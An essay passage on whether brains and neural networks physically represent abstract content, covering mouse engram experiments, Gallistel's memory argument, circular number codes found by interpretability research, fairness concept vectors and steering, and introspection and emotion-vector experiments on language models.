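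Researchers can now mark the cells that are active while a mouse learns something. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used mice in which active neurons in part of the hippocampus made a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the animals' food prevented this, so the researchers could choose when to mark cells. They withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and later put them in a different box where they had never been shocked. When light from an optical fibre activated the marked cells, the mice froze, a sign of fear. In 2014 Christine Denny and colleagues instead silenced cells that had been active during the shocks, and the mice froze less in the box where they had been shocked.

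In 2013, Ramirez and colleagues marked the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, then reactivated those cells with light while giving the mouse shocks in a second box. The mouse later froze in the first box, although it had never received a shock there. It didn't freeze in an unfamiliar box.

This experiment is strong evidence for memory traces. It answers Trumbull's objection that neuroscientists only correlate brain activity with remembering, and it meets the two requirements that the scanning studies don't. The mouse's brain uses the state, because altering the state changes what the mouse does. The state can also be wrong, since the mouse behaves as if the first box were dangerous when it isn't.

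But these experiments involve fear and place, which are less abstract than justice. The walls and smell of a box can affect a mouse, and freezing is a single, simple response. Nobody has marked the cells that are active while an animal learns an abstract principle and then used those cells to make the animal misapply it.

### Gallistel's challenge

The American psychologist Randy Gallistel is certain that memories are physical, but thinks most neuroscientists are looking for them in the wrong place. Mace and colleagues trace the usual hypothesis to Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain stores memories by changing the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. The introduction to a collection of articles called *What is memory?* describes a clear consensus that engrams, the physical traces of memories, are stored in assemblies of synapses.

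In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2021) replies that a connection between two neurons is an association, which, unlike a fact, doesn't support inferences. If you know only that JA is associated with BP, you can't tell whether they are neighbouring towns or co-owners of a carwash. If you learn that JA is BP's former wife, you can infer that JA isn't a town.

Gallistel's main example is the desert ant, which searches for food along a winding path and then runs straight home. To do this, it has to keep a running total of its movements. If it ends up 60 metres east and 25 metres south of the nest, the total is (60, −25). Reversing the signs gives the route home, (−60, 25), and the distance is √(60² + 25²) = 65 metres. So he argues that the ant's memory must hold quantities in a form its brain can add to and calculate with.

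In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to some food, then glued pig-bristle stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts went about 5 metres too far before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs stopped too early. The ants seem to have stored something like a number of steps, which misled them once their steps changed length. Gallistel points out that distances and durations emit no energy and that no sense organ detects them directly. If an ant can store a distance, it is hard to maintain that a brain can store only what has a colour or a smell. The experiment doesn't identify the physical record, though, whereas the work on number neurons found candidate states but didn't show that the patients used them.

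Gallistel is unimpressed by number neurons for two other reasons. First, their firing may express a memory without being the memory, just as a phone's screen displays a photograph stored elsewhere in the phone. Second, a separate neuron for each number would be a very inefficient code. A brain would need a million neurons to distinguish a million distances, whereas 20 two-state elements would be enough, because they have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. He suggests that the brain stores numbers inside neurons, in molecules such as RNA. He bases his case on estimates of speed and energy, and cites no experiment that has read a distance from such a molecule.

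The point about firing seems right, and it also applies to the scanning studies. The argument about associations is weaker. A single association isn't a fact, but many together could record one, as letters do in a sentence. The four-unit network described earlier stored the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) using only connections between pairs of units. If −1 is read as 0, this pattern is 1010, or ten in binary, which an ordinary adding circuit could use. On a larger scale, a language model's weights are only connection strengths, yet the model can identify who JA married and infer that she isn't a town.

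Number neurons respond to overlapping ranges of numbers, which also offers a reply to the charge of inefficiency. The brain could read a value from the relative activity of several neurons, much as three types of colour receptor let people distinguish a vast number of colours. This would suit approximate quantities better than an exact number such as 532,740,029, which probably requires a way of combining digits.

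Gallistel could answer that an ant has to update its total at every step and keep it for an hour, and that slowly strengthening connections through repetition won't do this. That is a serious problem for the simplest form of Hebb's theory. *Cellular computation and cognition* concludes that if Gallistel is right, every model relying entirely on such associations will fail. Even then, the memory would be a physical state that carries a quantity, which Egnor says is impossible.

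### How far can researchers intervene in people?

The scans are evidence against the view that abstract thought has no particular physical counterpart, because if that were true, a classifier trained on eight brains shouldn't be able to identify "ethics" in a ninth. They don't refute Egnor, who accepts that people need a working brain, or a follower of Aquinas who attributes the patterns to imagery. To test these views further, researchers would have to change a person's brain state and see whether the content of an abstract thought changed with it.

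Surgeons have stimulated the brains of conscious patients for decades. *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation* describes how Wilder Penfield and Theodore Rasmussen made epilepsy patients vividly recall past events this way. Egnor has often argued that such stimulation produces sensations, movements and memories but never abstract thought, and that no one has ever had a seizure that made them do calculus. However, an electrode affects huge numbers of neurons at once, so it is unlikely to trigger the long sequence of precise steps that calculus takes. Similarly, applying random voltages to a computer might make its screen flicker but would never make it complete a tax return.

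Stimulating the brain can interfere with abstract thought. In 1997 John Whalen and colleagues stimulated part of a patient's left parietal lobe, and the patient made more mistakes in simple multiplication. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to a region above and behind volunteers' right ears. The volunteers were then more lenient toward people who had tried and failed to harm someone. This is about as close as anyone has come to manipulating a sense of justice. The result suggests the region helps people take intentions into account, but the pulses affected far too many neurons to show that any particular state represents injustice.

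A better experiment would adapt the fair-trial test for networks to humans. While a person read about a fair trial, researchers would produce the pattern of brain activity that normally goes with judging a trial unfair, without changing what the person knew about the evidence. They would then see whether the person wanted a retrial. No existing technique can do this in a human brain, but researchers can record and change every activation in an artificial neural network.

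## Can a neural network hold imaginary numbers?

Mathematicians call a number such as 2 + 3*i*, the sum of an ordinary number and a multiple of *i*, a complex number. A computer program usually stores it as the pair (2, 3). To multiply two complex numbers, the program uses a rule that follows from treating *i* × *i* as −1:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

For example, *i* is (0, 1), and multiplying (2, 3) by (0, 1) gives (−3, 2), or −3 + 2*i*. So an ordinary computer has no special difficulty with imaginary numbers. But the pair has only derived content, because a programmer decided that its second number would count multiples of *i*. Another program could use (2, 3) for the third seat in the second row of a theatre. A network that calculates with pairs like these without anyone having set the convention would be a harder case for the critic.

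### Addition on a circle

Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which we add two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 12. Researchers often train small networks on the same kind of addition, usually with a larger divisor. The network receives a symbol for each of two numbers and must produce the symbol for their sum. The symbols are arbitrary, so the symbol for 7 doesn't indicate that 7 comes just before 8.

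Networks trained in this way tend to give each number a point on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. With 12 numbers, each could be 30 degrees further round than the last, going anticlockwise from 0 at the right. The coordinates of each point are the cosine and sine of its angle, and we can read them as a complex number:

| Number | Angle | Coordinates | As a complex number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
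| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 90° | (0, 1) | *i* |
| 6 | 180° | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 7 | 210° | (−0.866, −0.5) | −0.866 − 0.5*i* |
| 8 | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | −0.5 − 0.866*i* |

To add 7 and 8, we turn through 210 degrees and then 240. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so we land on 3. Multiplying the coordinates as complex numbers has the same effect. The first coordinate of the product is (−0.866 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.866) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0. The second is (−0.866 × −0.866) + (−0.5 × −0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The result is (0, 1), the point for 3, which is the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

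That point is also *i*. Adding 3 to itself gives 6, which is at −1, so on this circle 3 + 3 = 6 is the same calculation as *i* × *i* = −1. Mathematicians call the twelve points the 12th roots of unity, because raising any of them to the 12th power gives 1.

The match with *i* depends on 12 being divisible by 4. The usual experiments use 113 numbers, so a quarter of the way round the circle is 28.25 steps, and no number falls exactly on *i*. The closest is 28, at 89.2 degrees.

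### How researchers found the circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its sums. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. It started answering nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

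They found that each number had a point on each of five circles in the trained network, rather than on just one. The step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The network combines the coordinates of its two inputs using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of the sum of two angles, which amount to the rule for multiplying complex numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as representing numbers as rotations and composing them.

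The network needs several circles because one doesn't separate the answers clearly. Each circle gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the rotated point, so the correct answer scores 1. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. But the same answer scores −0.990 on the second circle. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

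This shows only that the circles are there. To test whether the network uses them, Nanda and colleagues removed ten directions from its activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Its error rose from almost zero to worse than random guessing. When they kept those ten directions and removed everything else, the error fell by half. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, and stronger than the brain scans of abstract words provided.

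### Why training produces them

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved how circles can emerge from random weights. In their experiments, a network with 512 hidden units learned addition modulo 23. Each unit has one weight for each of the 23 numbers, and we can write these weights as a sum of waves with different frequencies. At the start, each unit contains a weak mixture of all the waves. Training strengthens every wave, but a wave grows faster if it starts strong and if the unit's input and output weights are already nearly aligned at that frequency. A small lead grows until one frequency dominates the unit. Units start from different random weights, so together they cover all the frequencies.

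A single unit gives a poor answer, but He and colleagues also proved that most of the errors cancel if there are enough units and they are evenly spread. The correct answer then gets a bonus, the double of each input gets half that bonus, and all other answers get none. For 7 + 8, 15 gets the full bonus and 14 and 16 get half, so the network outputs 15. The proofs apply to a simplified network whose units square their totals, though the experiments used the more common rule that replaces negative totals with zero.

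The circles seem to come from the task rather than from a general tendency of networks to form them. Multiplying two complex numbers gives the same result in either order, which suits addition because 7 + 8 = 8 + 7. It doesn't suit rearrangements of five objects, where swapping the first two and then rearranging the last four usually gives a different result from doing the reverse. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier proof to tasks of this kind. In these tasks, each unit can settle on a pattern built from matrices, which are grids of numbers whose product can depend on the order of multiplication.

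*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) provides experimental support for this. Yildirim forced a network's activations to have a fixed length, so that it could store information only in their direction. On addition modulo 113, the network skipped the memorising stage, and its accuracy on new pairs rose from the beginning. On rearrangements of five objects, the same restriction stopped it from generalising at all in the time allowed.

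### Whole numbers in language models

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, where nothing rewards them for adding modulo 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights each and found that they arrange the numbers from 0 to 99 in a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. This helix combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with four circles instead of the usual one. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 37 shares a point with 7 on the circle for 10, and with all the other odd numbers on the circle for 2. These periods fit the decimal system, since the circle for 10 gives the last digit.

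Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by changing their activations during addition. For 12 + 5, for example, they might replace a model's activations for 12 with the helix's values for 37 and measure how much the model's score for 42 increased. In GPT-J, one of the three models, the average increase was 7.21 at the most effective layer. Copying in the complete activations from a prompt that contained the other number gave an increase of 8.34. The helix, which describes each number with only nine values, therefore recovered about 86% of the effect. It recovered less in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the figure was about two thirds. The model probably also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

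But language models don't use every circle that researchers find in them. Llama 3.1 8B, another of the three models, also arranges the months in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that, to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 to 8, August's number, and converts the result, 14, to February, instead of rotating the month circle as in the example with 12. It does the addition with its ordinary number circles for 2, 5 and 10. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 units help it add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

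The model's mistakes point to the same method. It correctly answered 82% of questions about intervals of up to 12 months, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, it often computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to turn it into a month. Feucht and colleagues could read the circle of months from the model's activations, but the model doesn't use this circle to compute the sum.

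### Do shared codes show that models understand numbers?

Different models represent whole numbers in similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in their number codes were the same in every model. They found no such agreement for other words. This agreement doesn't by itself show that the models have all learned the same truths about numbers.

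Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers don't by themselves show that a network understands properties such as odd and even. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same patterns in a simple tally of how often each number occurs in text, and a tally doesn't understand odd and even. The patterns also appeared in an LSTM, an older type of network, where the one that repeats every 10 numbers was stronger than in a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could work out a number's last digit from the transformer, and did no better than chance with the LSTM.

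For example, if a network places the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 on a line, the odd numbers are on average one place higher than the even ones. The positions therefore have a pattern that repeats every two numbers, but no single cut-off separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues proved that, in general, such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed.

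Interventions again provide better evidence. When Štefánik and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer, they fixed up to 30% of its mistakes in multiplication and up to 42% in division. This suggests that the model uses the pattern to produce its answer, though the method isn't a practical repair because they had to know the correct answer to apply it.

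Small models still make many such mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems without a calculator, and the best got 60.8% right. When one model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. We would expect this if the model kept track of odd and even separately from the exact digit, as a circle for 2 would allow. But Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the model, and similar-sized models from Meta and Google showed no such effect. These failures are also weak evidence about what the best models can do. Bolton and colleagues point out that language models have helped to solve open research problems in mathematics, and that commercial models often use a calculator for long sums.

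### What the circles represent

People might mean at least three things by saying that a network contains imaginary numbers:

1. Its states obey the algebra of complex numbers.
2. It uses roots of unity to represent remainders.
3. It has the concept of an imaginary number.

Networks trained on modular addition have states that obey at least part of the algebra of complex numbers. The points on the circle multiply correctly, but complex numbers can also be added, and the sum 1 + *i* isn't on the circle. The claim is also very weak, because a bicycle wheel's quarter turns obey the same algebra as those of the pointer described earlier, and a wheel that clicked into twelve positions would match the table exactly. But a wheel rolling down a hill doesn't represent *i*, or 3, or anything else, so structural correspondence can't be enough by itself.

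Nothing uses the wheel's position to represent something else, so a wheel that jams at 80 degrees hasn't misrepresented anything. In the trained network, later layers use the positions to choose an answer, and the answers become wrong when researchers remove the circles. Training also corrected the positions by changing the weights whenever they led to wrong answers. And the network can misrepresent its input. If we moved its point for 7 to the place for 8 on every circle, it would respond to 7 + 8 with the answer to 8 + 8.

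So there is a good case that the network uses roots of unity to represent remainders, although whether it is really adding is a separate question. The roots of unity are the vehicles of this representation, and the remainders are its content. In the example with 12, the network would represent the number 3 with the point (0, 1). This point has the coordinates of *i*, but that doesn't make it about *i*, just as writing "2" in blue ink doesn't make it about the colour blue. With 113 numbers, none of them is placed at *i*, and the network still works perfectly well.

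The network also lacks the concept of an imaginary number. It has no symbol for *i* and never has to calculate *i* × *i*. Someone can read a clock correctly all her life without hearing of imaginary numbers, even though their algebra describes how the hour hand turns.

A large language model is a much better candidate. It can expand (1 + *i*)(1 − *i*), solve *x*² + 1 = 0 and explain why *i* is neither positive nor negative. On a conceptual role theory, there would be strong reason to think that a state that guided all these inferences represented *i*. However, there seem to be no published studies of how language models represent complex numbers as a topic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Štefánik and colleagues, studied how models represent whole numbers, so the helix is not evidence about *i*.

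Such a study seems feasible. Researchers could look for a state that is active for "*i*", for "the square root of minus one" and for "*j*", which electrical engineers use instead, but not for the pronoun "I". They could then replace that state with the model's state for 1 and check whether the model gives the number's square as 1 instead of −1 while still getting the rest of the algebra right. For now, the evidence that language models have the concept comes from what they write.

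### Telling *i* from −*i*

Even a successful experiment of this kind wouldn't show that the state represents *i* rather than −*i*. Both numbers are square roots of −1, since (−*i*) × (−*i*) = *i* × *i* = −1. Replacing *i* with −*i* throughout a correct calculation gives another correct calculation. For example, (2 + *i*)² = 3 + 4*i* becomes (2 − *i*)² = 3 − 4*i*.

On the circle, this swap means numbering the points clockwise. Then 7 is at (−0.866, 0.5) and 8 is at (−0.5, 0.866). Their product is (0, −1), which is the new position of 3, so the sum is still correct. Trained networks don't favour either direction. In Nanda and colleagues' network, moving 14/113 of a turn clockwise is the same as moving 99/113 anticlockwise, and the two frequencies are equally strong. The later proof by He and colleagues implies the same for each unit. A unit's weights are real numbers, so any single frequency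 it learns comes with its mirror image.

The same problem arises for remainders after division by 12. If we replace every number except 0 with 12 minus that number, 7 + 8 = 3 becomes 5 + 4 = 9, which is also correct. A network trained only on the complete addition table for these remainders therefore learns nothing that distinguishes 3 from 9, apart from the labels we give its symbols. A language model is also trained on text about quantities, such as the fact that triangles have 3 sides, which gives it more information for distinguishing 3 from 9. But no collection contains *i* things, so this kind of information can't distinguish *i* from −*i*.

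Mathematicians have the same problem, so this doesn't prove that a physical state can't represent *i*. Shapiro (2012), in *An “i” for an i*, notes that in the language of complex analysis, anything true of one square root of −1 is true of the other, and asks how "*i*" could name just one of them. He answers that "*i*" works like a temporary name in a proof. A detective who knows only that there were two burglars can call one of them A and reason correctly about A, although nothing determines which burglar A is. In the same way, we can call one root *i* and the other −*i*. Shapiro also says, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, that two mathematical objects can be distinct even if no description separates them.

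The puzzle doesn't depend on Shapiro's wider view of mathematics, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that even a platonist who believes in a special realm of complex numbers has to explain how our word "*i*" refers to one member of it. An immaterial mind wouldn't help, because any fact it could grasp about *i* would equally be a fact about −*i*.

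## Is there a representation of justice inside a language model?

Unlike *i*, injustice has plenty of examples that researchers can show a language model. They can collect descriptions of cheating and exploitation, run the model on them, and look for something its activations have in common. They have to choose the examples, but they don't need a definition of justice.

### Making a vector for fairness

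The most common method begins with two sets of texts. Every text in set A involves the concept, and the texts in set B are similar but don't involve it. Researchers record the model's activations for each text at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

The double bars stand for length, so v is a direction with a length of one, known as a concept vector. To measure how strongly a new text with activations h involves the concept, researchers compute its projection score:

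s = v · h

This means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in h and adding up the results. To steer the model, they replace h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the push.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and four sentences produce these invented activations:

| Sentence | Set | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A student copies a classmate's exam answers | A | 6 | 5 |
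| An employer pays his nephew double for the same work | A | 4 | 7 |
| A man wears pyjamas to a restaurant | B | 1 | 3 |
| A woman sings loudly in a lift | B | 3 | 1 |

The averages are (5, 6) for the unfair acts and (2, 2) for the odd ones. The difference is (3, 4), with length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). On average, the unfair acts score 7.8 and the odd ones 2.8. If a sentence about a landlord who keeps a tenant's deposit produces (4, 5), it scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, which is closer to the average for the unfair acts. Steering the sentence about pyjamas with α = 5 changes its activations from (1, 3) to (4, 7), the same as those for the sentence about the employer and his nephew.

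The formula gives a vector for any two sets of texts with different averages, so what v separates depends heavily on set B. If set B consisted of recipes, v might only separate texts about people from texts about food. Steering raises the projection score by exactly α whatever v is, so we have to judge whether steering worked by what the model does next rather than by the score.

### Fairness in fourteen models

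*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed search for a fairness vector. It uses a psychological theory that divides morality into five concepts: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory's definition of fairness includes justice and rights, along with their opposites, such as fraud and exploitation. The researchers had a language model expand a standard collection of one-sentence scenarios to about 200 for each concept, and experts checked the results. For comparison, they used about 200 breaches of social convention, which are odd rather than immoral. They tested seven models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, each in a version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions.

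This is a good choice for set B. The fairness scenarios and the unconventional ones have the same format and nearly the same emotional tone, averaging 0.04 and 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the vector is unlikely to measure only how unpleasant a text is. But the scenarios in both sets describe violations. The "fairness vector" therefore points from breaches of etiquette towards breaches of fairness, rather than from unjust acts towards just ones, and at best indicates that a text concerns fairness.

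Yu and colleagues then computed projection scores for Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concept. The models did not see the labels. In all seven raw models, and for all five concepts, the relevant posts scored higher on average than non-moral posts at the best layer, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In a typical raw model, a random post about authority, the clearest concept, scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For loyalty, the least clear concept, the figure was 56%, and fairness was in between.

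So the vectors carry over from tidy scenarios to ordinary writing, but only weakly. Even these figures overstate how well they do, because Yu and colleagues took each result from whichever layer separated the posts best, and counted only layers where the moral posts scored higher. In the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B, the moral posts scored lower in about a third of the layers. For fairness, the order was reversed in parts of three of the four Llama models.

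The theory also predicts that fairness should be close to care, since both protect individuals, while authority and loyalty protect groups. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues suspect that training rewards compliance and so pushes fairness and authority together. A simpler possibility is that many unfair acts, such as copying in an exam, also break rules set by an authority.

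They also looked for sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in nearly the same direction as each vector. GPT-5.1 named these features from the web pages that activated them most, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the names. Some of the features for care seem apt, such as one for descriptions of extreme suffering. The published lists contain only four fairness features across four models, and they are an odd mix. One responds to laws and court decisions, another to corporate responsibility, a third to the idea that selfish people get what they deserve, and the last to the quality of medical evidence. A feature whose sample text recommends "distributive justice" is labeled "authority".

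### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To test whether the vectors affect the models' behavior, Yu and colleagues steered the models while having them rate moral statements from 1 to 5. They calculated each rating from the probabilities a model gave to the five answers. For example, if a model gave 3 and 4 a probability of one half each, its rating was 3.5.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept, the rating for a concept rose steadily as the researchers pushed the model further along that concept's vector, and fell when they pushed it the other way. The two exceptions involved care and authority, so the pattern held for fairness in all 14 models. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of α raised the fairness rating by 0.191 points, compared with 0.239 for care and 0.041 for authority.

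To compare models, the researchers expressed the push as a fraction of the usual length of the activations. At their strongest setting, a fifth of that length, the reported slopes imply these changes in the rating:

| Model | Raw version | Instruction-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 points | 0.28 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 points | 0.52 points |

On a five-point scale, a shift of half a point is a noticeable change of opinion, while a shift of 0.03 is negligible. The steering did little general damage, lowering scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested on it.

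The count of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems. A small enough push in almost any direction changes a network's output in proportion to the size of the push, and about half of all directions will happen to raise a given rating. Yu and colleagues tried all 32 layers and kept the one with the steepest reliable rise, so a random direction might well have passed the same test at one of them. We need to know how much larger the effect of the fairness vector is than the effect of random vectors of the same length, but they compared the steered models only with unsteered ones.

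Another of their experiments is harder to explain by chance. They chose a layer using the moral questionnaire, pushed the models along a vector from authority to care, and gave them a different questionnaire about personal values. The theory predicts, for example, that concern for others' welfare should rise and attachment to tradition should fall. Across six such measures in 14 models, 76% of the changes were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 84 separate tests would be. The experiment also concerned care and authority, and there was no similar experiment for fairness.

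Another limitation is that the questionnaire measures fairness by averaging scores for statements about equality and statements about proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). Someone who scores 5 for equality and 1 for proportionality gets the same average, 3, as someone with the opposite scores, although they disagree about what a just society would look like. A higher fairness rating therefore doesn't show which conception of fairness the model has moved towards.

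### Adding "justice" and asking the model about it

Another way to investigate a vector is to add it to a model's activations and ask the model what has changed. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For example, he made a vector for the word "justice" by recording the activations for the request "Tell me about justice" and subtracting the average for similar requests about other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

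A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials where Lindsey added nothing, it never claimed to detect anything. Many failures were odd. For example, after he added the vector for "ocean", Claude denied detecting an injected thought and remarked that the ocean was calm.

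Lindsey also checked whether the vectors just made Claude more likely to say yes to anything. They didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lindsey then used random vectors to test whether any disturbance of Claude's activations would make it report an injected thought. They did so only when they were much longer than the word vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

When Lindsey compared different kinds of words, Claude did best with abstract nouns, such as "justice", "peace" and "betrayal". Egnor might have expected the opposite, since he thinks matter cannot hold abstract concepts. But Lindsey made these vectors from requests to talk about a word, and a successful trial ends with Claude producing that word. The trials show that Claude has a state closely tied to "justice" and that its later layers can turn that state back into the word, but they did not require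 Claude to distinguish a just act from an unjust one.

A related experiment tested whether a word's vector can affect something other than the choice of that word. Lindsey inserted "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense, and asked Claude about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. The vector affected Claude's judgement of whether the word was deliberate, which is closer to how a stored concept affects a person's thinking.

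### Do models know what was added?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model claimed to detect anything when the researchers added nothing. When they did add a vector, the results depended heavily on the layer:

| Model | Claimed to detect an injected thought | Named the right concept |
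| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even without the apples, both models' guesses tended to be more concrete and more cheerful than the concepts the researchers had added. A model that could partly read the content of an injected vector should instead make near misses, such as "law" for "justice".

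Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what it is. When a model does name the right concept, they think this is because steering makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway. As evidence, they found that Qwen named the right concept much less often if they stopped adding the vector when the reply began, though they ran this test only on Qwen. They also found that putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand improved correct naming more than it improved detection in both models.

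Some of the detections are also doubtful. At one layer and strength, the same kind of steering made Qwen output the claim that it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and the claim that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. Reports of injected thoughts were more frequent than either, so the effect is probably real, but testing a model's claims about its own states requires careful controls.

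These results count against the idea that the models inspect a concept and recognise it. They count less against the idea that the vector for "justice" is related to justice, because Lederman and Mahowald themselves think that adding it makes a model more likely to talk about justice. A model whose default guess is "apple" is also unlikely to say "justice" by chance. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test Claude, so their explanation may not apply fully to it. If it does, Lindsey's successes with abstract nouns are evidence about what the vectors make Claude say, but not about what Claude knows of its own states.

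### What a better experiment looks like

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions rather than justice, but their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer to testing what a vector stands for. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the story never names it. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions have similar vectors, and the two main ways the vectors differ roughly correspond to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is.

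In one test, a user tells Claude how many milligrams of Tylenol they have just taken for back pain. The researchers changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the scores for emotions such as fear changed with it. The vectors must therefore respond to something about what the message means.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors influence Claude's choices. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings was rated 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if Claude had been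 choosing an activity in half of its comparisons, it would choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector added and 15% with the "hostile" vector added.

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 emotions. The better an emotion's score had predicted Claude's preferences without steering, the more steering with that emotion's vector changed those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. The earlier measurements predicted both the direction and the size of each effect, which shouldn't happen when steering with arbitrary vectors. This is good evidence that Claude uses roughly the same states that the researchers measured.

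They don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) goes further and questions whether these states function as human emotions do. Human emotions change what people pay attention to and how quickly they decide, whereas the vectors seem mainly to change what Claude writes. This objection doesn't apply to the claim that the vectors represent emotions, because someone can think about fear without being afraid, just as a thief can know that stealing is unjust.

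*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) raises a more relevant objection by testing how much of this a far simpler system could do. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that records which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each story, ignoring their order, and used the result to identify which of 12 emotions the story was about. This method was correct 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, even though the stories avoided naming the emotion. The other words in a story can still indicate the emotion, as when a story about grief mentions a funeral and an empty chair.

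The same could easily be true of fairness. Posts about unfairness probably contain words like "deserve", "cheated" and "rights", so averaging word vectors might separate them from other posts just as well as the concept vector did, though nobody seems to have checked. Barenholtz points out that averaged word vectors can't explain the results of steering or of experiments like the one with Tylenol, where the wording barely changes.

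### Would an untrained network give the same results?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the false positives that occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent in artificial networks. A probe on a language network with random weights told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but "superb" and "awful" still produced different activations, which the probe learned to classify. The obvious remedy is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and count only the trained network's improvement over that copy.

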